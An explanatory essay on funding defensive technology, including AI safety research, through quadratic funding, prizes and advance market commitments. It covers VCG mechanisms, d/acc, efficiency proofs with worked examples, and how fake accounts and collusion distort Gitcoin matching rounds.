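# Funding defensive and safety technology through quadratic funding, prizes and advance market commitments

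## Why do markets underprovide defensive technology?

Defensive technology helps people prevent, withstand or repair harm more than it helps anyone cause it. Examples include vaccines, software patches, indoor air filters and much AI safety research. Society usually gains far more from these things than their makers can earn, so private companies produce too little of them. Governments and philanthropists have mostly responded with grants, but there are other ways to fund this work. In quadratic funding, a sponsor tops up donations by a formula that favours projects with many small donors. An inducement prize is a reward announced in advance for reaching a stated goal or doing best in a contest. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy a product, or to subsidise purchases of it, once it exists and meets set terms.

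Which of these suits a given technology depends on what goes wrong in the ordinary market, and more than one thing does.

### One patching tool, a thousand hospitals

Suppose a tool that repairs security holes in hospital software costs $500,000 to build and is worth $2,000 to each of 1,000 hospitals. The total benefit is $2 million, four times the cost. A hospital that paid the full cost itself would lose $498,000, so none will. If every hospital paid $500, each would gain $1,500. But a hospital that kept its $500 while the others paid would gain $2,000, and its $500 would almost never determine whether the tool gets built.

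Free riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it. A public good is something that many people can benefit from at once and that is hard to withhold from those who don't pay. A published software patch is a good example because anyone can copy it, and one hospital's use of it doesn't reduce what is available to others.

The seller could try to exclude non-payers with a licence. That works if every hospital values the tool at $2,000 and the seller knows it. But suppose half would pay $3,000 and half only $1,000. A single price of $3,000 brings in $1.5 million and a price of $1,000 brings in $1 million, so the seller charges $3,000 and 500 hospitals go without, though supplying them would have cost almost nothing. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018), which proposed quadratic funding, makes the same general objection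 that exclusion shuts out people who could have benefited for free.

Most projects are not all-or-nothing. A patching tool can cover more systems or fewer, so somebody has to decide how much to spend. The efficient amount is the one at which the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals marginal cost, where a marginal benefit is the extra value that a person gets from the last dollar. If a project receives F dollars and is worth Vᵢ(F) to person i, the condition is

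V₁′(F) + V₂′(F) + … + V_N′(F) = 1,

because one more dollar of funding costs one dollar. A selfish donor looks only at their own term and stops giving once Vᵢ′(F) = 1. With N identical donors the sum on the left is then N, which means that the next dollar would have produced N dollars' worth of benefit and nobody gives it.

Voluntary funding can fall far short of the efficient level. Suppose a thousand hospitals benefit from the same defensive technology, and each hospital's benefit grows with the fourth root of total spending, scaled so that $500,000 buys each one $2,000 of protection. The efficient budget is then $500,000, but voluntary giving stops at $50 from all the hospitals combined. The fourth root is arbitrary and another curve would give a different figure, but with any such curve the shortfall grows with the number of beneficiaries. Real people are less selfish than this example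 assumes, and Buterin and colleagues grant that charity can work very well in fairly small groups, but a thousand hospitals is not a small group.

Writers on AI describe the same problem in several areas. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that a good test of what AI models can do costs its builder money but is also useful to regulators, corporate buyers and rival researchers. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) makes a similar argument about standby capacity and caution, because a developer that slows down bears the burden alone while everyone benefits. Exploratory safety research has large upfront costs and large spillovers (benefits to people outside the transaction), and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says it is very likely undersupplied for that reason.

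These arguments are theoretical, and none measures the shortfall. The nearest thing to a measurement is a comparison in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. The report compares private investment in generative AI, which was $33.9 billion in 2024, with known spending on resilience work, which makes society better able to absorb harm from AI. One British resilience programme totals up to £4 million. The report also records a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, which would change this comparison a lot, but the money is not yet spent and is meant for several causes. Even a small budget does not prove underinvestment, since there could be a shortage of projects worth funding.

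Markets do not underprovide every kind of defence. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of cyberattack and defence, implies that organisations spend too much on private protection whose main effect is to divert attackers to other targets. They probably spend too little on sharing warning signs, though this part of the argument rests on analogy rather than a derived equilibrium. The shortfall is in protection that helps someone other than the buyer, so increasing security spending in general is the wrong goal for a funder.

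*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) compares a firm's expected loss from a breach, p·L, with society's, (1 + e)·p·L. Here p is the probability of a breach, L is the firm's loss if one happens, and e is the damage to customers, partners and infrastructure as a multiple of L. If p is 5%, L is $1 million and e is 2, a complete fix costing $100,000 would not be worth it for the firm, which would save only $50,000 in expected losses, even though society as a whole would save $150,000.

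### Late bargaining, empty pockets and invisible success

If one health ministry buys the patching tool for all 1,000 hospitals, no hospital can free ride, and the ministry values the tool at the full $2 million. But the developer must spend $500,000 to develop it first. The ministry can then push the price down, because the developer is better off accepting any payment above the cost of delivery than making no sale. If the developer gets a fifth of the tool's value, it receives $400,000 and loses $100,000. A developer who expects this won't build the tool. This problem, in which a buyer forces down the price after the supplier has sunk its investment, is called hold-up.

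*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar problem. The provider of a language model first chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains over access fees with the firms that build on it. The provider may underinvest because the fees return only part of the value its safety work creates. But competition among the client firms pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, so commercial pressure is not always bad for safety. The paper covers everyday failures such as toxic output and leaves out catastrophic risks, and it would be rash to apply its results to them.

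Even a successful supplier may capture little of the value it creates. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, judged that the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of what their vaccines were worth, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. This is an opinion with no calculation behind it, but the direction seems right because the next developer looks at what the last one earned.

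Markets also underserve people who have little or no money. A vaccine that would save a child in a poor country creates demand only up to what the family or the health ministry can pay, and people who are not yet born pay nothing. A funding scheme could meet the efficiency condition exactly and still neglect the people with the most at stake, because Buterin and colleagues state that they maximise value in dollar terms and assume that resources have been distributed fairly by other means.

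Successful defence is also hard to see. In the essay *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid, but air filtering, pocket virus detectors and some ordinary precautions stop it within two months. People living through it could not tell from the outcome alone whether the filters had saved them or the virus had been weak. Similarly, a hospital that has had no breach cannot tell from that alone whether its patching tool prevented one. Customers, voters and donors therefore have little evidence that they should keep paying, and a funder who wants to pay for results has trouble identifying any. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on whether resilience measures work against AI risks.

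### Why not just ask people what it is worth?

An organiser could not reliably add up the benefits by asking each hospital for its figure, because the hospitals will misreport them. Each will say that the tool is worth very little to it if bills are proportional to reported benefits, and will exaggerate if nobody is billed.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules that give people reason to answer truthfully, or at least lead to a good outcome when people answer in their own interest. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) on that year's economics award explains the formal version, in which participants send messages to a centre and a rule fixed beforehand turns the messages into an outcome. The designer picks the rule knowing that participants will choose the messages that benefit them most.

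The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG), which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973, removes the reason to lie. Take three hospital groups and a tool that costs $300,000. It is worth $250,000 to group A, $70,000 to B and $40,000 to C, or $360,000 in all, so it should go ahead. The organiser builds the tool if the reported benefits cover the cost, and charges each group only the part of the cost that the other groups' reports fail to cover:

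| Group | Benefit | Other groups' benefits | Charge | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $250,000 | $110,000 | $190,000 | $60,000 |
| B | $70,000 | $290,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| C | $40,000 | $320,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

A's bill is calculated without A's own figure, so A cannot pay less for the tool by reporting a lower value. If A reports less than $190,000, the project does not go ahead and A loses its gain of $60,000. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so each group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do.

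The charges add up to only $200,000, so someone has to find the other $100,000. The shortfall is worse with the thousand identical hospitals, because the value to the other 999 always covers the cost, so every bill is zero and the sponsor pays for everything. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024) restates the general results that only VCG rules make truth-telling always best while choosing the efficient amount, and that their payments do not cover the cost of the good. *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025) notes that Clarke's version runs no deficit. In its standard form, though, that version assumes the cost has already been divided up. If it were split evenly, C would owe $100,000 for something worth $40,000 to it.

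The mechanism is also easy to cheat. If B and C agree to report $300,000 each, every charge drops to zero, even if the tool is useless to all three. One participant posing as two could do the same alone. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007) lists conspiracies and false names among its reasons, along with the missing revenue and the need for participants to disclose valuable secrets. A hospital, for example, would have to reveal what a breach would cost it. Rothkopf was writing about auctions and knew of no general VCG process in commercial use. Facebook has since sold advertising through one, so "not practical" was too strong for auctions. The verdict has held up better for public goods, and Buterin and colleagues call the mechanism "fragile to collusion and risky for participants". Their alternative pays a project the square of the sum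 of the square roots of its donations.

People also answer badly when they have no reason to lie, because they may not have a valuation for any payment rule to elicit. *d/acc* cites a study in which researchers asked what people would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and the answer was roughly $80 each time.

### Paying before or paying after

Funders who step in can pay before there are results, as with grants (push funding), or promise money in advance and pay only for results, as with prizes and AMCs (pull funding). Quadratic funding is usually closer to push funding, since projects receive the money without having to deliver anything specific in return.

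Suppose the $500,000 patching tool has an even chance of failing. A grant-maker pays $500,000 whether or not it works. A prize sponsor must promise at least $1 million to make the attempt worthwhile but pays only if the tool works, so the expected cost is also $500,000. With a grant, the grant-maker bears the risk of failure and must pick a capable team. A prize shifts that risk to the contestants, so a team without savings or investors cannot take part. The sponsor doesn't have to pick a team, but must define success tightly enough that no one can collect without delivering a tool that works. If several teams compete, each has a smaller chance of winning, so the prize has to be larger.

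Governments already fund some defensive technology. The UK's AI Security Institute gives seed grants of up to £200,000 to projects that safeguard societal systems, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, funds work on translating old C code into Rust, a safer language. Bengio and colleagues cite both examples, and also list prizes and advance market commitments among the tools open to policymakers.

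### Defence ahead of offence

A funder still has to choose which technologies to fund. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, with a preference for those that do not concentrate power. He calls this d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His argument is partly political. Buterin thinks Switzerland's mountains helped its unusually decentralised government survive by making the country hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people end up under whichever protector is strongest. Similarly, faster vaccines leave less reason to police the people who spread a disease.

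Profit alone will not produce the kind of defensive technology d/acc favours, because companies usually earn money by controlling access to something, and d/acc tries to minimise control. *d/acc* therefore calls public goods funding essential to the project. *d/acc Market Map* (Owocki, 2026) reports that Buterin's own funds, Balvi and Kanro, have given over $400 million for open-source biosecurity, pandemic prevention and cleaner indoor air. The figure comes from Gitcoin, which runs quadratic funding rounds and has a stake in public goods funding.

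The obvious objection is that many tools are dual use, meaning they can serve both attack and defence. Software that helps owners find and fix security holes also helps thieves find them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) lists nearly identical skills for cyber offence and defence, pairing reconnaissance with threat intelligence and malware development with security tool development. Nielsen thinks that most technologies are dual use in some sense and that sorting them into offensive and defensive is harder than it looks. Buterin concedes that the sorting will be imperfect but denies that this discredits the principle.

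Buterin seems right about the borderline cases, but they include some important technologies. An air filter is hard to turn into a weapon, but publishing a software patch shows attackers where the hole was, and many users will not install it for a long time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes critical systems that go unpatched for years or decades because they cannot stop running or because the software's maker has gone out of business. It concludes that attackers have the advantage against such systems and in biology, where a pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure.

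*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is even more pessimistic. It argues that defence would have to hold in every domain where a catastrophic weapon is possible, and that some future technologies may be far easier to use as weapons than to block. This is a strong argument against relying on d/acc alone, but a much weaker one against funding a particular filter or vaccine. The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that if superintelligent AI is only a few years away, defences that take decades to build will arrive too late, and so will money from slow funding mechanisms.

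### Four tests

Any scheme that pays for defensive technology can face the same four questions.

1. Additionality: what part of the outcome would not have happened without the funding? If a vendor would have released the patching tool a year later anyway, the funder bought one year of protection and should count only that.
2. Benefit to people who did not pay: how much of the value reaches them? A tool that all 1,000 hospitals can use does well here. A firewall that diverts the attacker to the hospital down the road does harm.
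3. Advantage to defenders over attackers: who gains more from the result, given how quickly each side can put it to use? A mechanism that only counts support cannot settle this, and Buterin admits that a fully neutral form of quadratic funding "would fund both sides of a war".
4. Resistance to manipulation: how much could someone gain by inventing supporters, colluding with other participants or meeting the letter of a target without its purpose, and what would it cost them to try?

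## How does quadratic funding work, and when is it efficient?

In a quadratic funding round, a sponsor puts up a matching pool and donors give to whichever of the listed projects they like. If the donations to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on up to c_N, its total funding is

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √c_N)².

The donations supply part of F and the sponsor supplies the rest. If 100 donors give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the sponsor. If one donor gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project receives $100, so the sponsor adds nothing.

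A project's total funding doubles if every donor gives twice as much, but quadruples if twice as many donors each give the same amount. Buterin and colleagues point out that this discourages fragmentation, because if a project's supporters split evenly between two rival versions, each version gets only a quarter of the original funding. A project with a single supporter gets no match, which is reasonable because it may be just a private purchase.

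### Why the square works

Buterin and colleagues proved that under the quadratic formula selfish donors reach the efficient amount, where everyone's marginal benefits add up to one.

Donor i chooses c_i to make V_i(F) − c_i as large as possible, where V_i(F) is what the project is worth to that donor. Differentiating the formula shows that a small extra donation raises F by (√c₁ + … + √c_N)/√c_i times its own size. A donor who supplies a hundredth of the sum of square roots therefore gets $100 of funding for the next dollar. The donor stops giving when that dollar brings back exactly one dollar of personal benefit:

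V_i′(F) × (√c₁ + … + √c_N)/√c_i = 1, or V_i′(F) = √c_i/(√c₁ + … + √c_N).

The right-hand side is the donor's share of the sum of square roots. The shares add up to one, so adding this equation over all donors gives V₁′(F) + … + V_N′(F) = 1, which is the condition for efficiency.

Suppose 100 people each value a security project at $50 × ln F, where F is its total funding in dollars. One more dollar of funding is then worth $50/F to each of them. Without a match, giving stops at $50, where another dollar is worth $1 to each person. The efficient amount solves 100 × 50/F = 1, so it is $5,000. Under quadratic funding with equal contributions, each extra dollar a person gives adds about $100 to the project's funding, so people give until 50/F = 1/100, which also makes F $5,000. Each person gives 50 cents and the sponsor pays $4,950. Society is about $18,000 better off than with unaided giving,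 after subtracting the sponsor's money.

The donors give $50 in total with or without the match. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* (Freitas, 2023) describes the mechanism as a way to learn what people want rather than to raise money, because the sponsor pays for nearly everything once there are many donors.

An ordinary match could do equally well in this example if the sponsor offered $99 for every dollar donated, but the sponsor would have to know that exactly 100 people benefit. The usual one-for-one match would get the project only $100. The quadratic formula sets each project's matching ratio from the donations to it.

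The funding depends heavily on the exponent. If the formula used cube roots and a cube instead of square roots and a square, the same 100 people would get $500,000 for their project. With an exponent of 1.5, they would get $500. Freitas and Maldonado (2022), in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, confirm that within this family of formulas, only the square gives the efficient amount when everyone contributes.

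The proof also assumes that value rises smoothly with funding, but the patching tool for 1,000 hospitals is all-or-nothing. If every hospital gave 50 cents, the formula would produce exactly the $500,000 that the tool costs. No hospital would want to withdraw, because funding would then fall about $1,000 short and the hospital would lose the tool. But if nobody else gives, a hospital has no reason to give. Buterin and colleagues suggest an assurance contract, under which donors get their money back unless the project reaches its target.

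### When the pool is too small

The least realistic assumption is that the sponsor has unlimited money. Buterin and colleagues first assume that taxes pay for the match, and show that funding falls short if donors consider their own tax bills. If the 100 people split the $4,950 equally and took their share into account when giving, funding would reach only about $2,500. A philanthropist's money avoids this problem because donors have no reason to give less to save it, but a philanthropist has a limited budget.

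For limited budgets Buterin and colleagues propose a capital-constrained version, which mixes the quadratic formula with plain donations:

F = α(√c₁ + … + √c_N)² + (1 − α)(c₁ + … + c_N).

The sponsor sets α, a number between 0 and 1, low enough that the money doesn't run out. With α at 0.1, a donor's next dollar in the example adds $10.90 to the project's funding instead of $100. Everyone still gives 50 cents, the sponsor spends $495 and the project receives $545. That is far too little, but nearly eleven times what the project would receive from unaided giving.

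*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) explains that Gitcoin's rounds usually have fixed pools of $50,000 to $200,000. The organisers calculate the match each project would receive under the full formula, then scale all the matches by the same factor to fit the pool. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) showed that this scaling is equivalent to the capital-constrained version, with α equal to the pool divided by the total match under the full formula. Most rounds also cap the share that any one project can take.

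The pool runs short quickly because the match grows roughly with the square of the number of donors. In the main categories of Gitcoin's seventh round, in autumn 2020, paying the full match would have taken about 12 to 20 times the money available. In the eighth round, which had smaller pools and four times as many donors, it would have taken 120 times the money available in one category. During the seventh round, new sponsors enlarged the main pools by a quarter, from about $120,000 to $150,000 each. The shortage eased slightly and then resumed growing, and Pasquini found no sign that donors gave more in response to the larger pools.

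Pasquini also found that donations shrank as the shortage grew, which fits the theory that people give less when they expect a smaller match. But the shortage grows throughout a round, so late donors may simply be less generous.

A small pool also distorts the split between projects. The sponsor should spend so that the last dollar produces the same benefit in every project, since otherwise moving money between projects would increase the total benefit. Buterin and colleagues argued that the capital-constrained version comes close to this when every project has many donors. By Pasquini's formula, it can be far off when some projects have few donors. With α at 0.1, funding for a project with 100 equal donors stops when another dollar would produce $9.17 of benefit, compared with $3.57 for a project with five equal donors. Moving a dollar from the five-donor project to the 100-donor project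 would therefore add $5.60 of benefit. The bias arises because the donors' own money goes to their project in full, which matters more when there are few donors and the match is small.

In one category of the eighth round, Pasquini estimated that the last dollar produced an average benefit of about $25 per project, with a standard deviation of $21. These figures are evidence of how uneven the rule can be. Pasquini inferred them from the donations, assuming that donors calculate as the theory says, and nobody has measured the benefits directly.

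*Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (Pasquini, 2022) proposes fixing this by paying projects only from the pool, in proportion to F, and keeping the donations for a later round. The paper argues that this makes the last dollar equally useful in every project. But its derivation assumes that everyone gives to every project, and its equations can then hold only if each project's marginal benefit exceeds the weighted average across all projects, which is impossible. The proposal may still be an improvement, but this proof does not establish that.

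The efficiency argument for the capital-constrained version treats the scaling factor α as fixed. In real rounds, the donations determine α, because a sponsor who doesn't know what people will give cannot choose the right value beforehand. Freitas points out that this is a different mechanism, and that nobody had shown it to be efficient.

### When donors lack information

The people in the worked example know that everyone else will give 50 cents. Freitas and Maldonado study donors who know only how much they themselves value a project and how likely other donors are to value it at any given amount.

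Take two hospitals, each of which values a project at either $1,000 × ln F or $4,000 × ln F, with even odds. With values of this kind, a hospital wants to give less when the other gives more. Since it does not know which kind of partner it has, it chooses a compromise: about $394 if its own value is low and $2,426 if it is high. The compromise is usually wrong after the fact:

| Hospitals' values | Efficient funding | Quadratic funding |
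|---|---|---|
| Both low | $2,000 | about $1,570 |
| One low, one high | $5,000 | about $4,770 |
| Both high | $8,000 | about $9,700 |

Funding is too low when both hospitals care little and too high when both care a lot. The errors disappear if value grows with the square root of funding, because a hospital's best gift then doesn't depend on what the other gives. Freitas and Maldonado call such conditions "knife-edge". If the benefits diminish more slowly than they do with a square root, the errors at the extremes reverse, so the projects that everyone values most get too little funding.

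They also compared quadratic funding with a planner who knows only the odds and picks a single funding amount. With logarithmic values and a large population, quadratic funding did no better than the planner. When the benefits of extra funding diminished even faster, quadratic funding's loss was nearly four times the planner's in a group of 200.

In the logarithmic case, the total loss levels off as the population grows, so the loss per person becomes very small. The comparison with the planner is also unfair to quadratic funding, because the planner knows the odds and real sponsors rarely do. If they did, they would have much less need of quadratic funding.

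A more practical problem is that few donors will work out their best gift. In Freitas's example, 1,000 people donate $1 each, and if one of them gives $2 instead, total funding rises by more than $800. Freitas expects most people to give whatever feels right and hope for a good match, and the formula magnifies any mistake they share. If the 100 people in the worked example gave $1 each instead of 50 cents, their project would get $10,000, twice the efficient amount. If they gave 5 cents each, it would get $500. Gitcoin's website showed donors an estimate of the match their gift would attract, which helped, but the estimate changed as other people gave.

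Donors can also be wrong about what a project is worth to them. If 100 people believe that a useless security scanner is as good as a working one, the useless one gets the same $5,000. A larger pool increases this waste.

Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds, and six complained that quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects. One said that donors lacked the time to read every description, so the result depended on how many people could recall a project's name. Another thought that some teams were better at marketing than at building. Eight interviews cannot show how much money was misallocated. The first of these two volunteers also thought that a team that promoted itself heavily but failed to deliver would lose support after a round or two. That is plausible for an app that people use every day, but less so for protective technology,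 because its users often can't tell whether it has worked.

Poor judgement among donors may also lower the quality of projects. *How does Observational Learning Impact Crowdfunding Outcomes for Backers, Project Creators* (2024), which models ordinary crowdfunding, finds that high-quality projects become viable only when backers know enough to recognise them. If this also holds for quadratic rounds, a security team would gain more by spending on publicity than on an audit its donors can't follow.

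A sponsor could instead ask experts to direct the money, but then the efficiency proof would no longer apply. As Freitas notes, experts who allocate a grant-maker's money are not spending their own and are not trying to maximise their own benefit. There is no obvious reason why four experts who agree should direct sixteen times as much money as one, so voting seems better suited to combining their judgements.

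The efficiency proof assumes that donors are purely selfish, but ordinary donors are not. Miller and colleagues prove that donors who care about one another push funding too high, because the formula already accounts for the benefit to others. The proof also assumes that each donor is one real person acting alone, and Gitcoin acknowledges on its *quadratic funding* page that meeting this condition depends on outside identity checks.

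### Whose valuation counts?

In the theory, a project is worth whatever the participants would pay for it. Buterin and colleagues had in mind a sponsor who wants to support public goods but doesn't know which ones. The donors' judgement is a sensible guide for such a sponsor, since people usually know more about their needs than a distant foundation does.

*A Mild Critique of Quadratic Funding* (2019) centers its critique on this measure, "currency-equivalent utility". The measure gives little weight to people with little money, as the market for vaccines does.

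Quadratic funding also underfunds protection against rare disasters when people underestimate the risk. Suppose an air filter would spare each of 100 people a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50,000, which makes it worth $50 to each on average. People who think the chance is one in ten thousand will value the filter at $5, and people who never think about it will value it at nothing. If everyone's valuation in the worked example were ten times too low, funding would fall from $5,000 to $500. The theory's standard would then treat $500 as the efficient amount, because it assumes that donors are right about their own interests.

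The formula doesn't count benefits to people outside the donor pool. If another 900 people would benefit from the security project as much as the 100 donors do, the efficient amount is $50,000, but the formula still provides $5,000. These 900 people may live abroad, be too young to donate or never have heard of the round. Preventing pandemics benefits people almost everywhere, so the shortfall could be very large.

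A project can also harm outsiders, for instance when attackers use a tool that defenders paid for. If 25 people each lose one cent for every dollar the project receives, the efficient amount drops from $5,000 to $4,000, but the formula leaves out their losses. Buterin and colleagues describe a variant in which people can donate against a project, and the square roots of those donations count as negative. In this example, the variant restores the efficient amount if the 25 people take part. Buterin and colleagues are cautious about it, partly because people could use it to defund speech they dislike.

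*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) offers another way to include outsiders, by adding a forecasting stage to a related quadratic mechanism. People forecast how a decision will affect everyone else, and their forecasts count alongside participants' preferences. This could help people who can't donate. But rewarding accurate forecasts requires outcomes to compare them with, and a once-a-century disaster provides very few.

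The simplest correction is for the sponsor to choose which projects may enter. Gitcoin's rounds already admit only projects that organisers have vetted by hand. A sponsor who reserves a pool for pandemic prevention has decided that the cause deserves the money, whatever donors think of the risk. Donors then decide only how to divide the pool among the projects.

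## How do fake accounts and collusion distort matching, and what stops them?

The efficiency proof for quadratic funding assumes that every donation comes from a different person who decides alone. The simplest way to break that condition is a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many people to gain influence or money.

Suppose a fraudster enters a worthless security scanner in a round and gives it $100. From one account, the donation earns no match. But if the fraudster opens 25 accounts and gives $4 from each, the square roots add up to 50 and the formula assigns the project $2,500. The sponsor owes $2,400 of that, and the fraudster's own $100 comes back because the project is theirs. In general, splitting a sum c evenly over n accounts gives

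F = (n × √(c/n))² = n × c,

so funding goes up n times. Each further account adds another $100 to the match, however small the separate donations become.

When the pool is fixed, this money comes from the other projects. Suppose the pool holds $12,000 and the honest projects would earn $21,600 under the full formula. Without the fraud, they share the whole $12,000. The scanner's $2,400 raises the total claim to $24,000, so the organisers can pay only half of each claim. The fraudster gets $1,200 and the honest projects get $10,800. If the fraudster used 217 accounts giving 46 cents each, the scanner's claim would equal all the honest claims combined, and the fraudster would take $6,000 unless the organisers had capped each project's share.

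Charging a fee for each account weakens fake-account attacks but doesn't stop them. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, studied this for quadratic voting, where a person who commits w tokens gets √w votes. If each account costs f, the attacker's best plan is to commit f tokens through each one on top of the fee, so a budget of a buys a/(2√f) votes. The attacker's votes grow in proportion to the budget whatever the fee is, and doubling the fee reduces them by only 29%. A fee that rose with each extra account would work, but the organisers would need to know which accounts belong to the same person.

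Bennett's team also replayed 50 past votes at five blockchain organisations as if the square-root rule had applied. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, about $75,000 spread over many accounts would have equalled the voting power of voters whose tokens were worth about $300 million. The same money in one account would have bought 1/259 of the votes needed. This assumes that nobody turns out to resist the attack, so the real cost would probably be higher, but it could rise a lot and still be far below $300 million.

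### When the donors are real

Collusion occurs when real participants coordinate to draw more money than the rule intends for them. Two people with enough money can do this. In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin points out that if two people each give M to a fake project, the match is 2M, with no upper limit. In the $12,000 round, two colluders who put in $10,800 each would take half the pool, as the 217 accounts did, and get their deposits back.

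*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a scheme in which AI developers would donate to safety research projects and the government would top up the donations using the quadratic formula. The paper acknowledges that the scheme needs basic defences against collusion and fraud. Fake donors are the easier problem, because a government can check that a company exists, but a few large companies that all know one another could collude much more easily than thousands of strangers.

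Project owners can also fund each other, which Pasquini calls reciprocal backing. Suppose two owners have $100 each and the matching pool is unlimited. If each gives $50 to their own project and $50 to the other's, both projects receive $200 and both owners gain $100. But an owner who accepts the other's $50 and puts all $100 of their own money into their own project gains $191, while the partner loses $50. In a single round, each owner does better by cheating, so the deal fails. But Gitcoin held a round every two or three months, and an owner who cheats in one round can expect no help in the next. Pasquini shows that collusion can be stable when rounds repeat in this way.

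In larger rings, members who keep their promises can still profit when some others break theirs. If 25 owners each promise to spread $100 evenly over all 25 projects, a member who keeps the promise profits as long as more than five of the 25 do so. When the pool covers only a twentieth of the full match, about 15 must keep it.

In Gitcoin's seventh and eighth rounds, about 20% of the donations that project teams made to other projects were reciprocated. The true figure may be higher, since the records may leave out some team members. But teams that use each other's software have an honest reason to support each other. Collusion should be most profitable between projects in different categories, because they don't compete for the same pool, yet Pasquini found extra cross-category reciprocity in only one of the three main categories. This pattern looks more like ordinary goodwill than organised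 cheating, although a few colluding groups could go unnoticed in the average.

A project can also pay its donors. Suppose it recruits 100 people to give $1 each and later pays each of them $3. The full match is $9,900. Even if the pool covers only a twentieth of this, the project collects $495 from the sponsor and $100 from the donors, pays out $300 and keeps $295. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) says that less legitimate projects had beaten more credible ones by using bots or promising kickbacks and airdrops (free handouts of a digital token). These schemes are fragile because any recruit can report them. *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding* (Jiajia, Lessa Bernardineli and Emmett, 2022) counts about 35 such reports in the eighth round.

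Most projects that mobilise supporters do nothing wrong. In *2PC agent wallets with verified human-in-the-loop* (2026), human.tech, a company that sells identity checks, asks for donations in a round for Ethereum security work and tells readers, "Even $1 counts." It does, and quadratic funding is meant to reward projects that find many small donors. Gitcoin describes a harder case, in which a company instructs four employees to donate to a project that benefits the company. All four would pass an identity check because they are different people, and they may sincerely like the project. Gitcoin concludes that the line between bad collusion and healthy cooperation is fuzzy, since both have the same effect on the match. A donation record can show that 200 people gave $1 to a project, but not whether they use the project or owed somebody a favour.

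### Sixteen thousand flags

Gitcoin's fourteenth round, in 2022, had 44,886 contributors. According to Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*, the fraud team flagged 16,073 of them as Sybils and stopped their donations from affecting the match. The team estimated that this prevented $879,000 of fraud, or 25.4%.

Of these flags, 9,358 came from a machine-learning model, 6,074 from fixed rules about suspicious behaviour, and only 641 from human reviewers. Reviewers also examined random samples of accounts, from which the team estimated that the round had about 9,916 Sybils (95% confidence interval 8,585 to 11,247). The team had therefore flagged about 162 accounts for every 100 estimated Sybils.

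If that estimate is right, at least 6,100 of the flagged accounts belonged to honest donors, more than one in six honest donors in the round. The number is higher if any Sybils went unflagged. The $879,000 overstates the fraud if it includes money these honest donors would have directed.

The error changed direction from round to round:

| Gitcoin round | Estimated Sybils, share of contributors | Accounts flagged | Flags per 100 estimated Sybils |
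|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.4% | 853 | 83 |
| 12 | 16.4% | 8,100 | 170 |
| 13 | 14.1% | 2,071 | 84 |
| 14 | 22.1% | 16,073 | 162 |

Gitcoin partly blames a cut in human reviews, from 12,000 in round 13 to 3,000 in round 14, which left the model relying too heavily on the fixed rules. The cut saved $10,000 to $15,000, too little to justify it in a round where the flags redirected hundreds of thousands of dollars. More reviews would still have left some doubt, because the estimate of 9,916 itself depends on reviewers' judgement, and a new donor with a new GitHub account can look a lot like a fake.

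Many of the flagged accounts were "airdrop farming", donating in the hope that a project will later hand out tokens to its supporters. Their donations diverted money from the matching pool, though that wasn't the donors' aim. Gitcoin allowed people to farm from one account but not from several. It had no clear rule on smaller favours. One project gave out collectible badges during the round, and community members noticed a jump in its donations. Another offered donors a special role in its chat group.

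### Proving that a donor is a person

Gitcoin also tried to limit the influence of fake accounts before they donated. Its Trust Bonus gave each donation 50% weight by default and up to 150% if the donor verified accounts with services such as GitHub, Google and BrightID. Unverified fake accounts still had some influence, and honest donors who skipped verification to protect their privacy had less influence than those who verified.

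Stricter checks would exclude more honest people. In a hypothetical round in the fraud team's brief, 20 of 100 accounts are fake. If 20 accounts pass every check and another 20 pass some of them, the other 60 have no say. If the round instead admits everyone and detection removes 15 accounts, two of them honest, seven fakes remain. The team, whose job was detection, prefers the second system. This preference has some merit because the mechanism is supposed to measure broad support.

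Proof of personhood is meant to give each person exactly one credential. Worldcoin uses biometrics, and BrightID uses a map of who is connected to whom. Bennett and colleagues warn that these systems intrude on privacy and exclude people who can't or won't enrol. Attackers can also buy credentials from real people, so a check only works if another credential costs more than it earns. In the $12,000 round, the 25 fake accounts earned an average of $48 each, so a $5 credential would not have deterred the fraudster.

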